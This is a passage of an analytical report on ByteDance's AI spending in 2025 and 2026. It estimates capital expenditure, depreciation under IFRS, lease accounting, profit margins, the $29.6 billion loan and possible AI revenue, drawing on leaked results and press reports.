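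Around the start of 2025, the brokerage Zheshang Securities expected ByteDance to raise its capital expenditure from 80 billion yuan to 160 billion yuan, according to Saxena in *China’s ByteDance to Spend $22 Billion on Tech in 2025*. The Financial Times reported around the same time that ByteDance planned to spend just over $12 billion, which ByteDance denied (TechNode, *ByteDance plans to invest 12 billion on AI chips this year*, 2025).

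| Original source | What the figure covers | Amount for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Zheshang Securities, forecast | all capital expenditure | 160 billion yuan ($22 billion) |
| Financial Times, January 2025 | planned AI infrastructure | over $12 billion |
| Financial Times, December 2025 | AI infrastructure | 150 billion yuan (about $21 billion) |
| Bloomberg, May 2026 | all capital expenditure | less than $35 billion (calculated) |
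| Asia Tech Review, 2026 | all capital expenditure | around $25 billion |

The January figure looks too low, but it may have covered little besides chips. It consisted of 40 billion yuan for AI chips in China and $6.8 billion for computing abroad, or about 90 billion yuan in total. Zheshang expected ByteDance to spend 90 billion yuan on computing power.

ByteDance spent nearly twice as much as Tencent, whose capital expenditure was 79.2 billion yuan, according to Simonetta's *ByteDance ready to invest USD 70 billion in data centres and AI*. The four largest American cloud companies spent a combined $410 billion, according to 丁 (2026) in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI*. But data centres cost less to build in China, so a dollar buys more computing capacity there.

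### How much went on AI chips

AI chips probably accounted for slightly more than half of the 150 billion yuan. A Reuters story by Rajan, citing the South China Morning Post, puts ByteDance's 2025 spending on Nvidia chips at roughly 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion), or 57% of the total. Reuters could not immediately verify the spending figure.

The 85 billion yuan figure needs some caution, because a week earlier the Financial Times had given the same number as ByteDance's 2026 budget for AI processors, as SiliconANGLE's *TikTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025) reports. The South China Morning Post's figure for 2026 was 100 billion yuan. The match may be a coincidence, or one of the newspapers may have reported the number for the wrong year.

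Zheshang's forecast of 90 billion yuan for computing power suggests a similar amount for 2025, but accounts differ on whether that figure includes data centres. Saxena includes them, while Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom* places them in the other 70 billion. If Saxena is right, chips alone would cost less than 90 billion.

The remaining $9 billion or so presumably paid for buildings, power supplies, cooling and networks. The Financial Times counted all of it as AI infrastructure, but some of it may also serve the older businesses. Douyin and TikTok need many servers to store videos and select what each viewer sees next, and the same data centre can do that work and run Doubao.

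### Costs that reduce profit at once

The table shows how IFRS usually treats the main costs of AI.

| Cost | When it reduces profit |
|---|---|
| Pay of AI researchers | as they do the work |
| Rented computing | as ByteDance uses it |
| Electricity | as the machines run |
| Promotion of Doubao | when the advertising runs |
| Owned chips and servers | over their useful lives, often about five years |
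| Owned buildings | over their useful lives, often decades |

Under International Accounting Standard 38, a company must deduct research costs immediately, but it must treat some later development costs as an asset if it can show, among other things, that the product is feasible and will probably earn money. ByteDance could therefore have spread part of its engineers' pay over several years. This would have raised 2025 profit, the opposite of what the April reports describe.

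Pay at ByteDance's chip design unit is one cost that reduces profit immediately. The unit employed around 1,000 people, according to The American Bazaar, citing the South China Morning Post. Assuming each employee cost $300,000 a year, the unit's pay would total $300 million. The researchers who build Doubao's models probably cost more.

A year's electricity for a data centre costs little compared with building and equipping it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia whose AI chips ByteDance possibly owns and uses. By October 2026 it could supply 221 megawatts to its computers, and Epoch AI estimates that it had cost $8.4 billion to build and equip. Running those computers at full power all year would take about 1.9 billion kilowatt-hours. At an assumed price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill would be just under $100 million before cooling, or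 a little more than 1% of the capital cost.

Inference costs rise as more people use Doubao. The assistant had nearly 60 million monthly users in November 2024, according to Saxena, and more than 300 million by May 2026, according to Simonetta.

### Leased data centres

ByteDance also rents computing outside China, partly because American export controls limit which Nvidia chips it can buy at home. The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that the company was spending billions of dollars on overseas leases to use Nvidia's best hardware legally. Zhang and Xing note that companies typically record such leases as operating expenses, so the $21 billion mostly excludes them.

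Much of this computing is in Johor, Malaysia. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, say ByteDance's relationship with the American cloud company Oracle made Johor the world's second-largest AI hub.

How ByteDance accounts for such a deal depends on who controls the machines. If ByteDance controls particular machines for more than a year, IFRS 16, the standard on leases, requires it to record an asset and a debt, then deduct depreciation on the asset and interest on the debt from profit. If Oracle decides which machines do the work, ByteDance is buying a service and deducts the fee as it uses the service.

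Accounting for rented servers as a service contract or as a lease makes little difference to net profit. Suppose ByteDance agreed on 1 October 2025 to rent servers for five years at $1 billion a year. A service contract would reduce 2025 profit by $250 million. A lease under IFRS 16 would reduce it by slightly more, because interest is highest at the start. Either way, most of the $5 billion commitment would reduce profit in later years.

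A company can also own the chips and rent the building that houses them. ByteDance may be doing this in Inner Mongolia, where a Chinese operator, VNET, owns the data centre. ByteDance would then deduct the rent as it fell due and depreciate the chips over several years.

### How slowly servers reach the profit figure

Suppose ByteDance put $20 billion of servers into service on 1 October 2025, nearly all of its reported capital expenditure for the year. If it depreciated them evenly over five years, the expense would be $4 billion in a full year but only $1 billion in 2025.

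The result depends on how long the company expects the machines to last, which is partly a judgement. Some people would argue for less than five years because AI chips improve quickly.

| Expected life | Yearly charge on $20 billion | Charge in 2025 after three months' use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $6.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 5 years | $4.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 6 years | $3.3 billion | $0.8 billion |

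Depreciation starts when a machine is ready for use, regardless of when the company paid for it. Chips still in a warehouse in December 2025 because a building or power supply wasn't ready would not have affected that year's profit.

Equipment bought in 2024 also added to the increase in depreciation, because 2025 was its first full year of depreciation. If ByteDance spent the reported $11 billion in 2024 and $21 billion in 2025 evenly through each year, on equipment that all lasts five years, depreciation on these purchases would be $1.1 billion in 2024 and $4.3 billion in 2025, an increase of $3.2 billion. If all the 2025 purchases came in the second half, the increase would be closer to $2.2 billion.

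These estimates are probably somewhat high, because buildings last much longer than five years. The same equipment would cost $6.4 billion in 2026, even if ByteDance bought nothing more.

### Whether equipment could have caused a 70% fall

AI alone would have had to reduce profit by $23 billion or more to explain the reported fall. An increase in depreciation of $2 billion to $3 billion is about a tenth of that amount.

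Depreciation alone could not plausibly have reached $23 billion. If servers last five years and were in service for a quarter of 2025, ByteDance would have had to buy $460 billion of them, more than the four American cloud companies spent on everything that year. Even if it had spent Bloomberg's maximum of $35 billion on 1 January and expected the machines to last only three years, depreciation would have been less than $12 billion.

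Lv's and Yang's sources also blamed research and model development, which would have had to add roughly $20 billion in charges. That is the pay of 40,000 more AI staff at an assumed $500,000 each. Based on the Financial Times's reporting, rented computing could account for several billion dollars, but it would have to cost far more than "billions" normally suggests to fill the gap.

A sudden write-off is another possibility. Accountants must reduce an asset's recorded value at once if the asset can no longer earn back its cost, for example because new rules make a chip unusable. For that to be the explanation, ByteDance would have had to write off nearly everything it bought in 2025, and the April sources didn't mention a write-off.

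Equipment purchased in the second half of 2025 is therefore unlikely to explain a 70% fall in profit, although it may well have reduced profit slightly. Changes in the value of preferred shares remain a better explanation for most of the fall. In 丁's account of Li Liang's reply, the second-half operating margin slipped only slightly, which is about what we would expect if depreciation had just begun. The Information's figures imply that the lower margin cost ByteDance $2 billion to $6 billion in that half, enough to account for some depreciation, higher pay and rent, and the slowdown in Douyin's e-commerce.

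### The 2025 sum

The next table uses The Information's figures, as 董 relays them. It counts everything between revenue and profit as a cost, including tax.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $155 billion | $200 billion | $45 billion |
| All costs (calculated) | $122 billion | $158 billion | $36 billion |
| Net profit | $33 billion | $42 billion | $9 billion |

ByteDance's revenue growth in 2025 covered the $36 billion in additional costs it recorded that year, including any increase from AI, with $9 billion left over. The real surplus was smaller if The Information's measure of profit leaves out options granted to AI researchers.

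The sum can't show how much AI cost, because the $36 billion increase also includes discounts on TikTok Shop, payments to creators, delivery, ordinary salaries and legal provisions. Revenue and profit would be the same whether AI accounted for $5 billion of the increase or $15 billion, with other costs making up the rest.

A $23 billion rise in AI charges seems less believable than a smaller one. It would mean that other costs rose by only $13 billion while revenue rose by $45 billion, so the rest of the business kept 71 cents of every additional dollar. In 2024 the company as a whole kept 21 cents. Advertising can be very profitable, but ByteDance was also expanding TikTok Shop and local services, where discounts and delivery are expensive.

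If AI charges rose by $10 billion, the rest of the business would have kept 42 cents of each additional dollar of revenue. That share is high but easier to believe, especially if existing staff handled much of the growth.

The total also doesn't show that AI spending was worthwhile. Without that spending, profit might have risen by much more than $9 billion. Revenue from advertisers and merchants funded the company's AI experiments, which reduced the profit left for shareholders.

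### What a cash view changes

A cash view counts the full price of equipment when the company pays for it, just as the full price of Mara's shelves left her bank balance when she paid for them. On this view, ByteDance's profit growth roughly matched the growth in its AI spending in 2025. Profit rose by about $9 billion, while capital expenditure rose by about $10 billion, from $11 billion to $21 billion.

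A fairer comparison adds depreciation back to profit, because subtracting both depreciation and capital expenditure would count the same servers twice. The next table does this using the five-year assumption, with purchases spread evenly through each year. It leaves out equipment bought before 2024 and assumes that the company received the rest of its profit in cash. Each row uses a different figure for 2025 capital expenditure. On the same basis, about $23 billion was left over in 2024.

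| Capital expenditure in 2025 | Profit plus depreciation | Cash left over | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $21 billion | $46.3 billion | $25.3 billion | up $2.2 billion |
| $25 billion | $46.7 billion | $21.7 billion | down $1.4 billion |
| $35 billion | $47.7 billion | $12.7 billion | down $10.4 billion |

ByteDance could therefore pay for its 2025 equipment out of that year's earnings at any of these levels, though the last row is a ceiling that it didn't reach. At the two reported levels, it had about as much cash left as the year before, despite $45 billion more in revenue.

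The amounts left over aren't all free to spend, because ByteDance also buys back shares from its employees and may have bought other businesses or made deposits on chips for 2026. But five weeks after the reports of a 70% fall in profit, Bloomberg's sources put 2025 profit at roughly $50 billion. If they were right, the amount left over in each row would be $8 billion higher.

Depreciation better reflects what a year's computing costs, since a server bought in December 2025 will mostly be used in later years. Cash spending is a better guide to whether the company can keep buying, and if purchases double every year, a company's profit will look healthier than its cash balance. According to Zhang and Xing, an investor told the Financial Times that being unlisted gives ByteDance more freedom to invest aggressively. Public shareholders might have objected that so little of the growth turned into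 cash.

### What AI earned in 2025

The leaked 2025 results don't list AI revenue separately, and no reliable public figure exists for what Volcano Engine or Doubao earned. Doubao probably earned very little directly. In May 2026, Simonetta wrote that ByteDance was reportedly still preparing paid subscriptions, which remain uncommon in China, and Doubao Work went on sale only in June.

Volcano Engine had paying customers, and ByteDance competed hard with Alibaba for them. We can roughly estimate how much ByteDance's AI models could have earned from how many tokens they processed. Developers usually pay by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Zhang and Xing report that daily use of ByteDance's AI services had risen sharply to more than 30 trillion tokens by October 2025, compared with 43 trillion at Google.

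If ByteDance had charged for every token at a hypothetical price of one yuan per million, and usage had been at the October level all year, it would have earned about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion), less than 1% of its revenue. At three times that price, it would have earned nearly $5 billion. But many of the tokens came from people using Doubao for free, and usage was lower earlier in the year.

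AI also earns money that a separate figure for AI revenue would miss. Asia Tech Review notes that ByteDance uses AI in TikTok and in its video editor, CapCut. If a better model leads someone to watch for longer or buy a product, ByteDance counts the income as advertising or commerce. Some of the $45 billion in additional revenue may therefore have come from AI, but ByteDance would have to compare users with and without the new models to find out how much.

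## Whether growth kept up with AI spending in 2026

In the first half of 2026, ByteDance's revenue rose by about $28 billion and its costs by $28 billion to $30 billion, so profit fell slightly. The company could easily afford the drop, but its planned spending on chips and data centres would be harder to absorb, because the top of the reported range is more than the business earns in a year.

### The first half of 2026

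Three sources told The Information that ByteDance's revenue rose around 30% to about $120 billion in January to June, while net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to about $20 billion. One of them said that more than 30% of the revenue came from abroad, according to 董. ByteDance did not comment, 凤凰网科技 reports.

The next table compares these figures with the first half of 2025. Costs again include tax.

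| | First half of 2025 (calculated) | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $92 billion | $120 billion | up $28 billion |
| All costs | $70–72 billion | $100 billion | up $28–30 billion |
| Net profit | $20–22 billion | $20 billion | down $0.2–2 billion |
| Net margin | 22–24% | 16.7% | down 5–7 points |

ByteDance's profit margin was 21% in 2025, and the company kept about 20 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as profit. In the first half of 2026, it kept none of the additional revenue as profit. If the margin had stayed where it was a year earlier, profit would have been $26 billion to $29 billion, so the faster rise in costs reduced profit by $6 billion to $9 billion.

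ByteDance was still growing much faster than its rivals. 虎嗅网 notes that Tencent and Alibaba, the two largest listed Chinese internet companies, each grew by about 10% over the same six months. Together they had $134 billion of revenue and $22 billion of profit, not much more than ByteDance had alone.

### What pushed costs up

The Information's sources blamed AI for the fall in the margin, and depreciation must explain part of it. On the same assumptions as for 2025, depreciation on everything bought since the start of 2024 would have been about $1.6 billion in the first half of 2025 and $4 billion to $5 billion in the first half of 2026, depending on how much the company is spending this year. If depreciation had grown only as fast as revenue, it would have reached $2.1 billion. The extra $2 billion to $3 billion accounts for perhaps a third of the lost profit.

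AI researchers' pay, rented computing and the cost of running Doubao for more than 300 million people probably took much of the rest. But ByteDance was also spending heavily on things that have little to do with AI.

One was discounts on Douyin, which raised the value of its vouchers before the "618" sale, a national shopping event that ends on 18 June, according to 36Kr's *抖音电商上半年GMV增速近20%，继续放缓但优于大盘*. A shopper who spent 2,000 yuan got 300 yuan off, compared with 200 the year before, and Douyin added vouchers worth as much as 6,000 yuan. The article puts Douyin's GMV at 4.4 trillion yuan in 2025, an average of about $310 billion every six months. Extra discounts worth 1% of sales would cost about $3 billion in six months, as much as the extra depreciation.

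Local services also added to ByteDance's costs. *抖省省诞生7个月* (周, 2026) describes how Douyin spent heavily to promote Doushengsheng (抖省省), a discount app that opened around March and reached 20 million daily users. TikTok Shop's costs must have grown too, since its GMV nearly doubled. If TikTok paid for the same share of each order as before, its spending on discounts and delivery also nearly doubled.

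AI was therefore probably the largest single reason for the lower margin, but the leaks don't rule out that discounts also cost ByteDance several billion dollars of profit. The difference matters for future profit because ByteDance can withdraw discounts within weeks, while the servers it has already bought will reduce profit for years.

### How the 2026 budget grew

ByteDance's first plan for 2026 set capital expenditure at 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion), only slightly more than the roughly 150 billion budgeted for 2025. The Financial Times reported the figures in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE.

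By May ByteDance had raised its 2026 capital spending plan. Two people cited in Feng (2026), *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, put the new figure at more than 200 billion yuan, or $30 billion. One of them attributed the increase to a growing commitment to AI and the rising price of memory chips, so some of the extra money buys no additional computing. ByteDance was also giving Chinese chips a larger share of the budget. The US had approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but the Chinese government had not yet let companies import it.

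Less than three weeks later, on 27 May, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was discussing spending up to $70 billion for the year. In June it added that the figure could reach $100 billion in 2027 if business conditions stayed favourable, according to Outlook Business' *TikTok Parent ByteDance Eyes Record $20 Bn Loan for AI Expansion*.

The reported budget rose from $30 billion to $70 billion in 18 days, but the two reports don't strictly contradict each other. "More than 200 billion yuan" is a minimum and "as much as $70 billion" is a maximum, so a budget of $50 billion would fit both. The reports may also cover different spending. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* mentions a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland. The Thai project alone would use up most of a $30 billion budget if ByteDance paid for it within a year, so either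 the work will take several years or some of the money isn't included in Feng's figure.

Bloomberg's sources said ByteDance would pay for much of the spending from its 2025 profit. But the $25 billion to $33 billion left after that year's equipment purchases would cover less than half of a $70 billion budget.

The profit ByteDance makes during 2026 will help pay for its AI spending. The next table assumes it earns another $20 billion in the second half, and adds back depreciation on the same basis as for 2025.

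| Capital expenditure in 2026 | Profit plus depreciation | Cash left over |
|---|---|---|
| $23 billion | $48.7 billion | $25.7 billion |
| $30 billion | $49.4 billion | $19.4 billion |
| $70 billion | $53.4 billion | short by $16.6 billion |

ByteDance could pay for up to around $52 billion of AI spending out of its 2026 earnings. Spending of $30 billion would be within that limit, but at $70 billion the company would have to use savings or borrow.

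The spending would affect profit later and for longer. If ByteDance spent $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027, yearly depreciation on equipment bought since 2024 would rise by $17 billion in 2027, from about $13 billion to $30 billion. Profit before that depreciation would have to rise by the same amount to keep net profit level. In 2025, a very good year, net profit rose by $9 billion.

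These figures are plans, and the higher ones came with conditions. ByteDance may also struggle to spend that much, because it can't freely buy the best American chips. Reuters reported in June that it was in talks to buy AI chips from the Shanghai company Iluvatar CoreX and was considering a similar deal with Baidu. Even $70 billion would be less than a tenth of the $725 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend in 2026.

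### The $29.6 billion loan

ByteDance began looking for outside money within a month of the $70 billion report. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Seeks $20 Billion In Its Largest-Ever Offshore Loan* (2026) described early talks on a loan that would add to the company's debt instead of replacing an older loan. Bloomberg's sources did not know what the money was for.

In early September, ByteDance raised the loan to $29.6 billion after banks offered more than $30 billion. It runs for three years, and ByteDance can extend it to five. In *ByteDance secures $29.6 billion loan in AI push, sources say*, Wu and Ngui (2026) report that nearly 30 banks took part and that Chinese banks supplied more than 60% of the money. Only SoftBank, which borrowed $40 billion to invest in OpenAI, took out a bigger loan in Asia this year.

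ByteDance told the banks that the loan was for "general corporate purposes", a standard phrase that covers almost any use. Wu and Ngui's sources said the loan would mainly support AI. One of them said it would pay for projects outside China, and that ByteDance has agreed to buy capacity in many of the data centres being built in Southeast Asia. If ByteDance uses the loan to rent capacity, part of the money may never count as capital expenditure, so the $29.6 billion should not simply be added to the $70 billion.

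Despite the loan's size, its terms suggest that growth can pay for AI. The loan is unsecured, so the banks could not seize any particular asset if ByteDance failed to repay. One of Wu and Ngui's sources said the banks were "counting purely on ByteDance's name". They must therefore expect the company to repay from its ordinary earnings.

The lenders also charged ByteDance less than it paid on its previous offshore loan. The new interest rate is 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for the cost of borrowing dollars overnight. The previous rate was 0.85 points above SOFR, according to Dina (2026), in *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*. If SOFR is 4%, interest would come to about $1.4 billion a year, or 3.5% of a $40 billion profit. Lenders who doubted that the company could afford its plans would have wanted a higher rate or some collateral.

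Profitable companies often borrow. 丁 notes that Tencent sold bonds worth almost $4.7 billion in June, its largest sale since 2020. ByteDance may have borrowed because it needed dollars abroad, even if it had plenty of cash in China. It earns most of its revenue there in yuan, and the government limits how much money companies can move out of the country, but it has to pay for data centres in Malaysia or Thailand in dollars.

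The loan still matters because it is almost three times the $10.8 billion that ByteDance borrowed in 2024, some of which only refinanced an older loan, and it would more than cover the $16.6 billion shortfall if the year's budget reached $70 billion. If the budget stays near $30 billion, ByteDance doesn't need the loan to pay for equipment. A second loan of this size in 2027 would be a much clearer sign that AI spending had exceeded what the business could fund.

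### Slower growth in China

Douyin's shopping business is still growing, but more slowly each year. 36氪 reports GMV growth of 220% in 2022, 80% in 2023, 46% in 2024, close to 30% in 2025 and just under 20% in the first half of 2026. Sales during the 618 event rose about 19%, below the 24% to 25% Douyin had expected.

The commentary on 虎嗅网 puts growth in the first half at only 15% but doesn't name a source. 36氪's figure of just under 20% is the better estimate, because 36氪 presents it as exclusive information and also gives the internal target. However, a manager in Douyin's shopping business told 36氪 that the information was inaccurate, without offering other figures.

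Douyin has been looking for new growth in its mall, a section where people search for products as they would on an ordinary shopping site. The mall officially accounts for 40% to 50% of GMV, but former employees told 36氪 that most of those orders begin with a video or a live stream, and that purchases from people who search on their own make up only about 10%. One said an experiment had found no additional sales from the mall, only purchases that had moved there from videos. If they are right, shopping on Douyin still depends on how much time people spend watching, which can't grow much further in China.

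Local services slowed too. 虎嗅网 estimates growth of around 30%, compared with 50% in 2025.

Oddly, ByteDance's total revenue still grew slightly faster than in 2025. The commentary's author guesses that revenue grew by less than 20% in China and more than 40% abroad. About 70% of revenue came from China, so growth of exactly 20% there and 40% abroad would raise the total by only 26%. For the total to grow by 30% with growth in China no higher than 20%, overseas revenue would have to rise by at least 53%.

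Exchange rates may account for the difference. Press reports from early 2025 used a rate of about 7.3 yuan to the dollar, but 丁's conversion of the loan in September 2026 implies a rate of 6.7. If the yuan was worth 5% more on average in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, domestic growth of 18% in yuan becomes 24% in dollars. Overseas revenue would then have needed to grow by only 44%, which fits the author's guess.

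Growth in dollar revenue that comes from a stronger yuan does little to pay for AI, because ByteDance pays most of its staff and promotional costs in yuan, so those costs rise in dollars too. A stronger yuan does make imported chips cheaper.

### Growth abroad and the American joint venture

TikTok's growth looks more secure than Douyin's. Overseas revenue probably rose by $12 billion to $15 billion in the first half of 2026, assuming growth of 44% to 53%. TikTok Shop's GMV rose by 92%, or $24 billion, according to Momentum Works. At a take rate of 10%, which covers fees alone, that would add $2.4 billion of revenue, at most a fifth of the overseas increase. A take rate of 20%, which includes merchants' advertising, would double that to $4.8 billion.

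Until January 2026, the biggest risk to this growth was a US ban, which could have removed TikTok's largest source of revenue at once. ByteDance kept the American advertising and shopping revenue when it sold most of the data-security business to the joint venture, so the deal reduced the 2026 figures little, if at all. TikTok has since started a programme to bring established brands to TikTok Shop, 董 reports.

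The venture also puts pressure on ByteDance's profit margin, though 36Kr's April report gave no amount. Sacra estimated American revenue at $27 billion in 2024, so $15 billion per half-year would be a cautious guess for 2026. If ByteDance paid a hypothetical 5% of that for the venture's services, it would spend $750 million in six months and lose about 0.6 points of margin, compared with an actual fall of at least five points.

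### How much AI could bring in

AI revenue could also help pay for the equipment, but ByteDance had hardly begun to charge ordinary users for AI in the first half of 2026. Doubao Work could have contributed at most a few weeks of subscription revenue.

Businesses are the more immediate source of money. 虎嗅网 ranks ByteDance's cloud business second in China, behind Alibaba's. Over the summer the company reorganised Doubao, Volcano Engine and the workplace app Lark to sell AI to companies together. Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature* reports that its chief executive, Liang Rubo, promised more resources for this market. Liang told staff in August that more than 90% of Lark's new customers also buy its AI products, according to 丁. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many customers there are or what they pay.

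Even without revenue figures, we can estimate how large the AI business would have to become to match the increase in depreciation, which is $17 billion under the largest spending plans. If 5% of Doubao's 300 million users paid $5 a month (the 5% and the $5 are hypothetical), ByteDance would earn $900 million a year. To earn $17 billion at that price, it would need more than 280 million subscribers, nearly everyone who uses the app.

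Selling computing to businesses could plausibly bring in more. At a hypothetical price of one yuan per million tokens, traffic at its October 2025 level would be worth about $1.6 billion a year. Ten times as much paid traffic would bring in $16 billion, which is conceivable within a few years given how fast usage of AI services has been growing. However, ByteDance would have to spend more on electricity and staff to serve those customers, and free users of Doubao would still occupy many of the chips.

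The quality of ByteDance's models will affect how much it can charge. 董 describes the company as somewhat behind Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek, whose recent open models come close to the best American ones at coding and longer tasks, and cost much less to use. Customers have little reason to pay for a closed model if a free one works better. In July, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told an internal meeting that the company would not train its models on the outputs of American ones, even if it fell behind Chinese rivals for a while. 丁 quotes Zhang as saying the company should be willing to give up some short-term gains for long-term goals.

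Video is the exception because Seedance is among the world's leading video models. Generating video takes far more computing than generating text, so a popular video model could quickly raise both revenue and costs.

ByteDance may earn more from AI by using it in its older businesses than by selling subscriptions. If better recommendations raised its revenue by 3%, the company would take in over $7 billion more a year at its current rate of sales, without needing new customers.

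### Signs from the second half

ByteDance's results for the third quarter of 2026 do not seem to have leaked by early December. Reports from its individual businesses suggest that the company has become more concerned with profit since the summer.

According to 周, Douyin's local services business continued to cut subsidies in September and began to judge its staff more by the advertising they sell. For some types of shop, advertising now counts for 80% of the assessment. 36氪 expected the shopping business to revise its growth target for the second half. In the United States, the increase in TikTok Shop's fees reported in August would bring in about $200 million more by the end of the year if sales continued at the pace of the first half.

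These measures should raise the margin, although cutting subsidies may also slow growth. Rising depreciation will lower the margin. On the same five-year assumption, depreciation would be about $1.5 billion higher in the second half than in the first if the company spends $30 billion this year, and $3.5 billion higher if it spends $70 billion.
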